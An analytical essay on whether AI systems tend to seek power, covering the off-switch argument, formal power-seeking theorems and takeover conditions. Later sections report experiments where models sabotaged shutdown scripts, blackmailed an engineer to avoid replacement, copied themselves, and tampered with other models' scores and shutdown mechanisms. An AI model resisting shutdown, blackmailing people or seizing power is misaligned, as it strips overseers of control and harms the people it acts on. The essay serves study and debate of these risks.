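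Russell's remedy is to make the robot unsure what people want. Suppose the person reaches for the switch only when the robot is about to do harm worth −2, perhaps by knocking over a child on its way to the kitchen. With the switch disabled, the expected value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−2) = 0.85. With the switch left alone it is 0.95, so the robot does better to let her stop it. This works because her decision carries information that the robot lacks. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would again do better to disable it. *SurvAIval* (2026) summarises the related theorem by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others, which states that a robot certain of its objective gains by disabling the switch unless the person in charge of it is perfectly rational.

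In all these versions the robot protects itself only for the sake of the coffee, but training might lead a machine to value such means for their own sake. In reinforcement learning, the reward is what the designers ultimately want to maximise, while the value of a situation is how much reward the agent can expect from then on. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* considers agents that confuse reward with value and so treat progress towards a goal as the goal itself. An agent told to shut itself down might then get credit for each step towards shutting down, and stay on indefinitely to get more. If the same confusion occurred with money or access, a machine could come to desire power for its own sake without natural selection.

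### The 2019 debate

LeCun replied to Russell that he understood the argument but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build a superintelligent machine yet foolish enough to give it "moronic objectives with no safeguards". Most of the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence* is about whether designers would have to make such a foolish mistake for the machine to be dangerous.

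LeCun's first point was that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee, so people can turn it off then. This is true if the task has a definite end and the robot knows it has reached it. Bostrom had described a harder case in 2012. An agent with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips might finish them and then repeatedly check that there were 32, acquiring more equipment for each test. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the agent would continue as long as checking carried no penalty and it had nothing better to do. Designers who anticipate this problem can penalize checking or tell the agent when to stop.

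LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than hardwired ones. If they weren't, he asked, why don't orangutans try to dominate? He is partly right in the coffee model. Keeping the switch disabled is worth only 0.05 to the robot, while the coffee is worth 1, so a slight inconvenience would deter the robot from doing it. But the strength of an instrumental goal depends on the value of the task and the size of the threat, and the goal can be as strong as the final one if failure is otherwise certain. Perhaps orangutans don't try to dominate because they would gain little by it, in which case the instrumental argument explains their behavior as well as LeCun's does.

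Zador questioned whether attacking people would be the best plan in any realistic model, since people might retaliate or build armed robots to protect themselves. He compared Russell's solution to answering "which two numbers add up to 4?" with 642 and −638, which is correct but not the natural choice. He said a robot powerful enough to ignore retaliation would have countless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid. Zador has a good point about violence, but a robot that shields its off switch is clearly seeking power.

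The longest argument was about safeguards. LeCun compared Russell's worry to a warning that cars without brakes would kill people. The warning is true, but nobody would leave out the brakes. Russell answered that people build machines with badly chosen objectives all the time, and mentioned social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun responded that Facebook, his employer at the time, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Both thought this proved their case, Russell because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, and LeCun because Facebook had noticed and changed the objective.

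The Facebook example supports both of them up to a point. It shows that competent engineers do give bad objectives to powerful systems, and that a company can correct those objectives. But Facebook's system had no means of stopping its engineers from changing it. LeCun expected machines to be much easier to correct than people, since engineers can edit a machine's objective directly, whereas society has to influence people through education and law. That is an advantage provided the machine lets engineers make the change, and Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument that agents have reason to preserve their goals gives a reason to doubt that a sufficiently capable machine would.

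LeCun said that laws give people instrumental goals, such as not stealing, because they want to avoid punishment. This fits badly with his claim that instrumental goals are weak. It also illustrates a danger Bostrom had described, that an agent that behaves well only because doing so serves its goals will stop when good behaviour no longer serves them. Russell gave the example of the fossil-fuel industry, which he said had foreseen global warming decades earlier and outmanoeuvred the people trying to restrain it.

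LeCun also thought that a second machine, built solely to neutralise a rogue one, would always win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones. Yoshua Bengio, the moderator, thought Russell was worried that such defenders would carry weapons and could also have badly chosen objectives. LeCun answered that they would be more like police, with authority only over other machines. He also pointed out that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous, since engineers trained each one in advance and it then carried out its task without reference to the objective. This reply is now weaker than his others, because developers sell agents that plan and act over many steps.

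By the end, LeCun thought he and Russell agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be open to change, and people must change them when harm appears. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine with enough power to threaten humanity and a bad objective that nobody could modify. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but that Russell would not.

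Neither side established how likely power-seeking is. Russell proved that it is the best plan in one model he designed, and LeCun and Zador described other models in which it is not. To settle the disagreement, they would have had to work out how often gaining power is the best policy in a realistic environment, across a range of objectives that designers might plausibly install. They would also have had to check whether training produces agents that find the best policy. Researchers have since proved theorems about the first question and run experiments on the second.

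### Should AI have goals at all?

Bengio's views have changed the most since then. In an interview recorded in April 2026, he told Rob Wiblin that in 2019 he had avoided thinking hard about loss of control because he wanted to feel good about his work, and had told himself the danger was far off. He now leads research at LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build what he calls Scientist AI.

Bengio and LeCun presented their rival proposals in consecutive talks at a workshop in Montreal on February 5, 2026. According to *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026), an attendee's notes, Bengio thinks current models pick up hidden goals such as self-preservation both from human writing and from later training on human approval. He would begin with a system that has no goals and predicts events without favouring or opposing them, much as we can use the laws of physics to predict an explosion.

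The first of the proposal's two main parts concerns the training data. A language model trained on the sentence "the earth is flat" becomes more likely to write such sentences. LawZero would change the sentence to "Author A wrote that the earth is flat", which is true, and train the system to estimate separately the probability that the earth is flat. The system should then treat a person's expression of ambition or fear as a fact about that person to explain, rather than something to imitate.

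The second part is what *AI Safety* (2026) calls consequence-invariant training. Some predictions affect what they predict. For example, a widely believed forecast that a bank will fail can make it fail by causing depositors to withdraw their money. If training rewarded a system for forecasts that came true after publication, the system could learn to make forecasts that caused their own fulfilment, in effect steering the world. Bengio would therefore score the system only on data that already exist, so that nothing its predictions cause can improve its score.

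Bengio also proposes a measure of whether a predictor is acting as an agent: the probability that some goal comes about if people use the predictions, minus the probability if they do not. A high score means the predictions are pushing events towards the goal. He argues that this is very unlikely to happen by accident, because achieving anything difficult takes many coordinated choices. If a Go player had a 1% chance of finding each right move by luck, the chance of finding 100 in a row would be 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. The calculation rules out luck, but training could still push a system towards a goal systematically, so the safety of the design depends on the restrictions on training.

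Without goals, Scientist AI would have no instrumental goals either. Fortune (2026) reports that it would not try to persuade or please anyone, and that Bengio therefore expects it to be far less prone to strategic deception. But most customers want AI that can act. Bengio suggests using the predictor as a guardrail, which would estimate how likely another system's proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high. He also suggests building an agent from the predictor by asking it how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal while meeting a safety goal.

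The coffee problem can return at this second stage. If asked only about the coffee, an honest predictor would report a 95% chance of success with the switch intact and a 100% chance with the switch disabled. A program that chose the option with the higher number would disable the switch, even though the predictor wanted nothing. Preventing this would depend on whether the people who wrote the safety goal counted disabling the switch as a violation. Bengio's design still has an advantage over a robot trained to deliver coffee, because the predictor would have no motive to conceal what disabling the switch would do.

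LeCun would keep the goals and rely on hardwired guardrails. He said in Montreal that the system would apply them while it plans, using a model of the world to predict what each action would do. He contrasts this with fine-tuned language models, whose restrictions someone can always get around with the right prompt. A guardrail that forbids an action also avoids the weakness of a fixed penalty, which a valuable enough task can outweigh. LeCun told TIME that designing the guardrails is easier than people think, because it resembles writing laws. But as with the coffee robot's penalty, the designers would still have to define interference, and the machine would have to predict correctly which actions would interfere.

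The two designs look similar in their finished form. Each combines a predictor of consequences, a goal supplied by people and a rule about what is too dangerous to do. Bengio concentrates mainly on making the predictor honest, while LeCun concentrates mainly on controlling the planning. Neither has yet shown that his design works at the scale of the leading models. LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of Wiblin's interview, and a full-scale model would cost billions. Bengio also limits his guarantee to harm that an AI does of its own accord. Someone could still remove the guardrail or tell the AI to look after itself.

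### Planning and imitation

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, thinks machines that plan towards goals will be dangerous by default, and he has criticised LeCun's design for that reason. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) starts from the fact that a machine choosing its actions at random would never build a successful company or invent a new science. A machine that does such things must have some way of finding the right actions, and he thinks only two ways work in practice. Either the machine searches for actions that bring about the future it aims at, or it imitates people who already know what to do.

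Byrnes describes the first kind of machine as ruthless because it searches for any action that raises its score. Its designers may start with the idea that people's happiness is good, but the search turns this into maximising the probability that people are happy, which could be done by forcibly drugging them. Similarly, a rule against lying becomes a rule against getting caught lying. Machines that imitate people do not have this problem by default, because most people are not ruthless. Byrnes puts present language models mainly in this group, but does not expect imitation alone to produce a superintelligence.

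His account reverses LeCun and Zador's argument from evolution. He says that human brains plan towards goals too, but evolution gave people social instincts that restrain them. A machine that never evolved would lack those instincts as well, and nobody yet knows how to build a reliable substitute.

The weakest part of the argument is the sharp division between planning and imitation. One reader objected that developers are adding more and more reinforcement learning to language models, and that a model might learn to plan while keeping the humanlike values it had absorbed from text. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed simulation and emerge with new sciences of their own. Something in the simulation must have determined which new ideas survived, and he argues that it could only have been whether the ideas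 worked. Over the centuries, that test would dilute whatever the models had first learned from people.

The reader answered that people in the same box would also keep what worked, but their social instincts would stop them from becoming ruthless. If models can acquire something like those instincts by imitation, they might keep them too. Byrnes assumes in his thought experiment that learning from results wears such values away, but he would need to show that it does.

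## Do most goals really favour gaining power?

A law degree would be useful to most people for something. For most of them it is still not the best plan, because it takes years and costs a great deal, and plenty of people who would be better off with one never apply. Arguments about AI and power often run together three claims that come apart in the same way:

- Power would help with most goals.
- For most goals, the best plan includes seeking power, even after allowing for the costs and risks.
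- The systems that training produces will in fact seek it.

Few people dispute that power is useful. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out, for example, that a program playing an Atari game has to avoid virtual death whether it is trying to finish the game or only to see new screens. People disagree mostly about whether the best plans for most goals involve gaining power, and about what kind of systems training produces.

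In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) stresses that the degree of power-seeking also matters. He finds money useful for many of his goals and hopes to receive his salary every month. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, and he thinks most people find the prospect of ruling the world rather unappealing. An argument for catastrophe has to show that machines would pursue power to a degree that very few people do.

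### One ending or three

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made the best-known attempt to prove the claim about best plans, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They cite LeCun and Zador's essay among works suggesting that people fear power-seeking machines because they imagine them as human. They set out to derive power-seeking from the layout of an environment, without assuming human-like instincts.

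A small example shows the core of the result. A robot stands between two doors. The left door leads to a room where it will shut down for good. The right door leads to a hallway with three other rooms, and the robot can settle permanently in whichever it likes. We don't know what the robot values, so we give each of the four rooms a value at random, with no ties. Each room is equally likely to have the highest value, and three of the four are behind the right door, so a robot that wants the best room will go right three times in four.

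The result is the same for any four different values. The numbers 1, 2, 5 and 9, for example, can be assigned to the four endings in 24 ways. The 9 is behind the right door in 18 of these and on shutdown in 6. Turner and colleagues mean "most" goals in this sense. They start from any goal, rearrange its values among the states of the environment, and count how many of the resulting goals favour each choice.

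More endings make the tendency stronger. With 99 rooms off the hallway, the robot would go right 99 times in 100. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, a video game that ends when a ghost catches the player. Staying alive keeps thousands of other possibilities open, so the best play avoids immediate death under most ways of scoring the game's states, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring.

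They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the total reward an agent can collect from state *s* onwards if it acts perfectly, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for starting in *s*, which the agent can no longer influence. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each step counts compared with the one before. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the values in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown room has a power of 1/2, the average of one random value, and the hallway has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such values.

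### What the example leaves out

The robot in the example knows exactly where each door leads, can end up in only finitely many places, and always finds the best rule for what to do in each state. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks involve hidden information, and that even superhuman trained systems rarely act optimally. They expect their main conclusions to carry over to these cases, but did not prove it in that paper.

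The robot must also be patient. If γ is 0, it cares only about the next place it enters, so it compares the shutdown room with the hallway and ignores the rooms beyond. The two are equally likely to have the higher value, so the robot goes right only half the time. The paper's broadest result about shutdown applies to agents at the opposite extreme, which care only about their average reward over an unlimited future.

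Even a patient agent need not always head for the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where going to that state is a detour for most goals. This can happen because they measure a state's power as an average across goals, so a few goals that benefit greatly from the state can raise its power even if most goals are better served by another route.

Thorstad objects to how the theorem counts endings. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. In each state, the agent does something like counting sheep. If we put ten such states behind the left door, ten of the thirteen endings are on the left, so by the same reasoning the robot will go left 77% of the time. If that prediction is right, engineers could solve the problem by telling machines about Dreamland. If it is wrong, presumably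 because any sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, then counting endings is not a good way to predict what agents do.

The second answer is surely right, and it limits the theorem. Swapping values at random treats an agent as just as likely to love one of two nearly identical rooms and hate the other as to feel the same about both. Most recognisable goals assign similar values to similar outcomes. Still, Dreamland doesn't show that real machines would accept shutdown. If a machine has a goal in the outside world, both a shutdown room and a dream will usually serve that goal badly, however many dreams there are.

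Thorstad also argues that Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not about the catastrophe people fear, which is machines taking control from humanity. A machine might avoid shutdown by copying itself to another computer and then leave people alone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient, optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they write that they do not yet understand when an agent that seeks power will tend to take it from others.

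### Which means survive random desires?

Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, later published as *Instrumental Divergence*, addresses the question using decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. He supposes that an agent has random final desires and pursues them rationally, and asks which choices it then becomes more likely to make. He finds that the agent is biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its own desires, and making choices that give it more options later.

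The robot already illustrates the bias towards more choices. To see the bias against chance, suppose the robot has three options: settling in room A, settling in room B, or tossing a coin that sends it to room C or room D. If the values of the rooms are random and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the coin toss is best only about 29% of the time, rather than a third. This is because it is worth the average of two values, and averages tend to be middling. An agent that lets its desires change is also leaving something to chance, because its future self may pursue things it does not want now.

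Gallow finds no similar bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources or improving oneself. If an agent's desires range at random over every detail of the world, it is as likely to dislike a world in which it has taken the resources as to like one. Money helps with nearly everything that people want, but people's desires are not random. To conclude that an agent would favour taking resources, we have to assume something about what it wants, for instance that it cares about paperclips and is indifferent to who owns the steel.

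The biases Gallow does find are also a weak basis for predicting a takeover. Thorstad reports his argument that disempowering humanity could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. A bias against leaving things to chance could likewise count against a risky grab for power as easily as for one. *The Veto Variable*, which defends instrumental convergence, replies that its argument starts from what it takes for a goal to persist and does not assume random desires. But it grants that knowing an incentive's direction without its size is not enough for a prediction.

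### Would an agent protect its goals?

Rhys Southan and colleagues, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, dispute one of the means that Gallow accepts. They argue that a rational agent has no general reason to preserve its goals. Suppose a chess robot rewrites itself to care about draughts. It may be doing everything its chess goal requires until the change, and afterwards it no longer has that goal. So it never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time.

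If we still think the robot was foolish to give up chess, we are criticising its choice of ends. Southan and colleagues distinguish choosing ends for good reasons from choosing suitable means to the ends one has, and instrumental convergence relies only on rationality about means.

A commenter on the LessWrong page for *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* thinks this is a debate over words. The commenter writes that we should fear a machine that has a goal incompatible with human values and wants it in the way that Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Gandhi would presumably have refused a drug that would make him a murderer next week, because he would still have cared about the victims when he was offered it.

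This reply works for the cases that matter most to safety. If engineers plan to retrain the chess robot next Tuesday, the robot decides today whether to resist, while it still wants to play chess. The timing problem is a stronger argument when applied to an agent that simply drops a goal, and it is a good reason not to assume that a machine's goals will stay fixed if nobody interferes. It does not directly weaken the case that an agent would seek survival or resources, because the agent can want these for the sake of whatever goal it currently has.

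### Power that cannot be ranked

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney takes a view between those of the theorists and their critics. He measures an agent's power by how freely it can set the odds of different outcomes. He proves that if one position lets an agent do everything it could do from another, and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position extends what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, an agent that cares about anything at all is practically certain to choose it, and will give something up or take some risk to get there.

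Survival roughly fits this pattern. A destroyed agent can only do nothing, while a surviving agent can do nothing or choose something else. Gallow objects that some results of this kind make the usefulness of power trivial, because power is obviously useful if it means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up. Tarsney accepts that his first results are elementary, but he thinks they can still help to predict behaviour, just as results about free information are helpful even though information is never quite free.

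Real choices usually involve trade-offs, which may make it impossible to say which position is more powerful. Tarsney proves this by constructing a pair of positions. With four possible outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
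|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if three of the four outcomes would do | 1 | 5/6 |
| Chance of success if only one of the four would do | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the veto, while one that is hard to please wants the power to promote its favourite. We can't say which a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing something about how goals are distributed. A politician who could either block any bill or double the chance of one bill passing would face a similar choice, and her decision would reflect her politics more than her appetite for power.

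### Goals that ask for little

The table also suggests why some goals give little reason to seek power. Suppose the robot between the two doors is content with any ending worth more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shutdown room will satisfy it nine times in ten. If the right door is slightly harder to open and the robot prefers to save effort once it is satisfied, it will go right at most one time in ten, instead of three times in four.

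The preference for saving effort is essential, because a robot that was content with all four endings and picked one at random would still end up behind the right door three times in four. Giving a machine a small task is not enough either. The coffee robot's goal was only one cup, and it still gained by disabling its off switch. It would leave the switch alone only if it treated a 95% chance of success as good enough and had some reason, such as saving effort or obeying a rule, not to go further.

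Short-term goals also discourage power-seeking, because gaining power takes time. Suppose an agent could spend ten steps gathering resources, achieving nothing meanwhile, and would then achieve *k* times as much at every later step. The investment is worthwhile only if *k* is greater than 1/γ¹⁰. The agent's output would have to nearly triple if γ is 0.9, but rise by only about 11% if γ is 0.99. An agent whose task ends before the ten steps are up has no reason to invest.

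Developers could therefore make machines safer by giving them modest goals and short time horizons, provided training really instilled them. This is difficult commercially as well as technically, because someone who wants a machine to run a business or find a cure for a disease has reasons to want it to plan years ahead and not settle for the first adequate result.

### When near-total power is within reach

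Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence becomes much more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. The problem of ranking different kinds of power then disappears. An agent with absolute power can both prevent outcomes it dislikes and promote ones it likes, so agents would want it whether they are easy or hard to please. No agent is likely to have absolute power, but coming close would be nearly as attractive.

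He adds that an agent may not be tempted to seek power if its prospects are already very good or if doing so has very large downsides. Suppose a machine can achieve a fraction *q* of the most that its goal allows by cooperating with people, and practically all of it with near-total power. An attempt to gain that power succeeds with probability *p* and leaves the machine with nothing if it fails. The attempt is then the better plan whenever *p* is greater than *q*.

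For present systems, *p* is presumably very small. A superintelligence without rivals might have a *p* of 0.99, so the attempt could become worthwhile for it even if it wanted the same things as a weaker machine. Whether it did would then depend on *q*. A machine that draws up a hospital's rota might get 99.5% of what it wants by doing as it is told. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible would get only a tiny fraction of what the planet's metal could supply, so even a poor chance of taking over might be worth the risk.

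This weakens the reassuring argument's inference from "does not desire power" to "will not seek it". The inference is most reliable for weak machines and becomes less reliable as *p* rises, and we would expect greater intelligence to raise *p*. But it doesn't fail for every superintelligence. A machine might have a modest goal, or it might care enough about people to count their loss of control as a serious harm. It might also object to seizing power as such. Tarsney thinks that if we allow for such an aversion, no one can be certain that an agent will choose power, although an attraction to power would be just as likely if we knew nothing about the agent's goals.

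He also considers a future in which many powerful agents check one another, as people and states do now. Nobody there can hope for anything like absolute power, and pursuing power can mean giving up other good things, such as a quiet private life. Instrumental convergence would then predict relatively little about what agents do.

One agent's power also does not always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers, but are so meek that each would go along with any other suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way, which would often be the case for a machine with badly chosen goals.

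Tarsney does not estimate how likely a superintelligence is to seek power, because he does not claim that its goals would be anything like random. But he says a 50% chance would be more than enough to worry about.

### From best plans to trained systems

Two papers extend the theorems beyond perfect agents. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, replaces the assumption that an agent acts optimally with the weaker one that it is retargetable. Roughly, an agent is retargetable if changing some setting, such as the reward it receives in training, can redirect it from one outcome to others. If every setting that sends the robot to the shutdown room has three counterparts that send it to the other rooms, then most settings send it to those other rooms, even if it plans badly. The result covers agents that choose at random among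 good-enough options, as well as some that learn from experience.

In *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar ask what difference training makes. They assume that an agent has learned one of the many possible goals that fit its training rewards equally well. These goals match in situations that came up in training but may differ in others. If the agent then meets a new situation where it can avoid shutdown, training has not determined the values it gives to the unfamiliar outcomes, so the same kind of counting applies to them. Under some simplifying assumptions, Krakovna and Kramar prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

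Thorstad's most important objection, which applies to both papers, is that their results count rearranged goals, but a mind does not get its goals by rearrangement. Suppose he can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values the outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values would make him a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements would make him a criminal of some kind. Yet the added options make him little more likely to commit a crime, because the values he got from his upbringing were not assigned at random. Turner and colleagues partly accept this point, writing that designers usually try to specify a good reward, although it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

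So the question is how well training carries good values into new situations. Thorstad describes an agent trained to open chests with keys, which also learned to value the keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks such failures are typical of very simple systems. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours for research if it were a superintelligence seeking a cure for cancer as fast as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

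The answer is evidence that the model understands what people object to, which the chest-opening agent did not. But an answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what an agent will do when breaking a rule would help it finish a task. Correcting the behaviour can also make it harder to detect. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that because power-seeking often produces results that earn reward, penalising it whenever somebody notices may teach a system to do it discreetly or where no one is watching.

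The most sweeping recent criticism is that the idea is too vague to be useful. In an October forum post, *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) argues that the usual definitions are so unclear that they may never have produced a meaningful prediction. On the best reading Arepo can find, the thesis predicts AI behaviour poorly, yet people still use it to interpret events such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Arepo also groups it with other sweeping predictions made before there was evidence, few of which came true, and recommends replacing it with something better grounded.

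The word "incoherent" is too strong, because Turner and colleagues and Tarsney give exact definitions and prove theorems from them. The criticism applies better to the informal thesis. People often use that thesis to predict that machines will seize control, but none of these theorems proves that they will. A poor record for armchair predictions is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show whether this one is false. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) takes a more useful approach by treating the thesis as conditional and measuring how often models' answers show the reasoning it describes.

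## Do present AI systems seek power?

Most experiments on this question give a language model a task and then arrange things so that it can finish only by doing something its users would object to, such as disabling the program that is about to switch it off. Models sometimes do it. There are at least four possible reasons, and they have different implications for a superintelligence:

- Staying on may be a means to the task, as it is for the robot that fetches coffee. If so, the model should stop resisting once the task is done.
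- The model may be imitating stories in which machines fight for their lives. Its behaviour should then depend on how much the situation resembles such a story, and training on different stories should change it.
- The model may be following a badly worded instruction, because nobody made clear that shutting down matters more than finishing. Clearer wording should then end the resistance.
- The model may have a lasting desire to survive or to hold power. It should then resist in many kinds of situation, even when it has nothing left to do.

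A single case of resistance fits all four. The informative experiments change one feature of the situation and check whether the model still resists.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025, Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine they were running on. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, frequently sabotaged the shutdown program and carried on, sometimes even when Palisade had told it to allow the shutdown.

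Researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar test to find out why. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, reports 1,000 runs of each version of the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, another model from that year.

| Situation | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown comes before the model can hand in its answers | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice that it must comply | 84% |
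| The same, with a clear statement that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the shutdown will also wipe the model and replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

Gemini was less resistant than the 7% suggests, because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to hand in the answers early or save them. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage. In the last three versions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied in all 500 runs.

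The last two rows are strong evidence against a powerful survival drive in these models. A model with a drive to keep running for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist after handing in its answers as before. With no resistance in 1,000 runs, the true rate is probably below about 0.3%. The models could still have a milder preference for survival that a clear order overrides.

Gemini may also not have believed the threat. In the version with advance notice, it failed to comply at once in 16% of runs. In 89% of those, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. It resisted without raising this possibility in fewer than 2% of all runs. But such doubt makes its compliance less informative, because a model that doesn't expect to be wiped has little reason to resist.

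Google DeepMind attributes the model's resistance to shutdown to ambiguous instructions. One reader of the post objected that the model had reasoned just as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, and complied only because it currently gives more weight to explicit orders. The reader argued that users can forbid individual undesirable shortcuts but cannot list every one that a cleverer model might find. One of the researchers replied that resisting shutdown because it would interrupt a particular task is different from a general habit of self-preservation instilled by training. The researcher thought that this task-specific reasoning, together with ordinary obedience, explained all the results.

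The experiments cannot show whether a model resisted shutdown because its instructions were badly worded or because it was protecting its task. An order that ranks shutdown above the maths also removes the model's reason to finish the maths, so both explanations predict that the model will comply. But the researcher's distinction matters for safety, because a model that resists only to protect its current task will stop when the task ends, whereas a general habit of resisting would carry over into situations nobody had thought to test.

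Palisade had meanwhile run a follow-up with o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4. According to Futurism, it told the models that they must allow a shutdown even if their task was unfinished, and that this took priority over every other instruction. Resistance fell but often did not disappear. When the DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording in their own test, it worked less well than theirs. An order that looks clear to a person can therefore fail, so ordinary ambiguity does not fully explain Palisade's results. The Week reported that Palisade said it had no robust explanation for them.

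### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) tested 16 leading models in simulated companies, giving them control of an email account (TechTalks, *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment*, 2025). The best-known scenario came from Anthropic's earlier tests of Claude Opus 4 (quoted in Willison, *Agentic Misalignment*). The emails implied that a new system would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Models often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer called off the replacement. Claude Opus 4 did so 96% of the time in the main version. Peter Salib, a legal scholar, wrote that essentially every model in the study was willing to attempt blackmail, corporate espionage or even murder to avoid being shut down or replaced.

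Anthropic also ran the scenario without a threat to replace the model or a conflict between its goal and the company's plans, and blackmail almost disappeared. In another version, the researchers told the model that its replacement would have the same goal. An agent that cares only about its goal would then have no reason to blackmail anyone, since its successor would carry on the work. Blackmail fell considerably but did not stop. Explicit instructions against such behavior also reduced blackmail but did not end it.

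Badly worded instructions are a poor explanation for the blackmail, because no ordinary reading of them permitted it and a direct prohibition did not reliably prevent it. Protecting the task explains much of the behaviour, but it explains the blackmail that remained when the successor had the same goal only if the model doubted that assurance. The model may still have been acting on a lasting desire. It may also have been imitating fiction, since the plot resembles a thriller, with a secret affair, a deadline and a compromising email that the model happens to find.

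Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. If models were merely playing along with an obvious fiction, we might expect the reverse. Perhaps Claude behaved better when it suspected that somebody was watching. But the result does not rule out imitation, because a model can reproduce the plot of a story without first identifying it as a story.

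In 2026, Anthropic re-examined why Claude 4 had chosen blackmail. Its researchers considered several hypotheses and decided that the main cause was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). They wrote new training material in which fictional AI characters face similar pressure, behave well and explain their reasons. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test.

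This fits the imitation hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because training can suppress a behaviour whatever its origin. The perfect score may also come partly from newer models recognising such a famous test.

Researchers at the University of California found that models will sometimes protect other models too. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* lists their methods, which include inflating another model's test scores and tampering with the mechanism that would shut it down, often without any explicit incentive. Neither a desire for their own survival nor a need to protect their own task explains this. The researchers suggested that the models may be reproducing the human habit of protecting loved ones and even strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents (Fortune, 2026).

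### Did Hinton's chatbot want to live?

Geoffrey Hinton draws a bolder conclusion from such tests. In a London lecture in July 2025, he described a chatbot that learned it was about to be replaced and copied itself to another server. He said that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down".

The April 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine compares this story with transcripts from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. Apollo had instructed the model to advance renewable energy at all costs and told it that nothing else mattered. A company email then said that the company no longer wanted to pursue that goal and was therefore replacing the model, and described how the model might copy itself. The essay concludes that the model cared about the shutdown only because a human had told it to care. Hinton said he had relied on a paragraph in the safety report for Claude 4, then gave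 his general argument that survival is a subgoal of any goal people give an AI.

The transcripts are only a weak objection to that general argument. Apollo gave the model a goal about energy, not survival, and the model protected itself to pursue that goal, as Hinton would expect. But Apollo also told the model that nothing else mattered, which removed considerations that might have restrained it, such as obeying the company, and did part of the planning for it. The experiment is evidence that a model may protect itself when people give it one overriding goal and an easy way to do so, which is a much narrower claim than Hinton's about *any* sufficiently intelligent agent.

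The essay is more convincing against Hinton's remark that such models "want to survive like we do". The models in DeepMind's test complied with shutdown when they had no more maths to do, whereas a person who finishes a job usually still wants to be alive.

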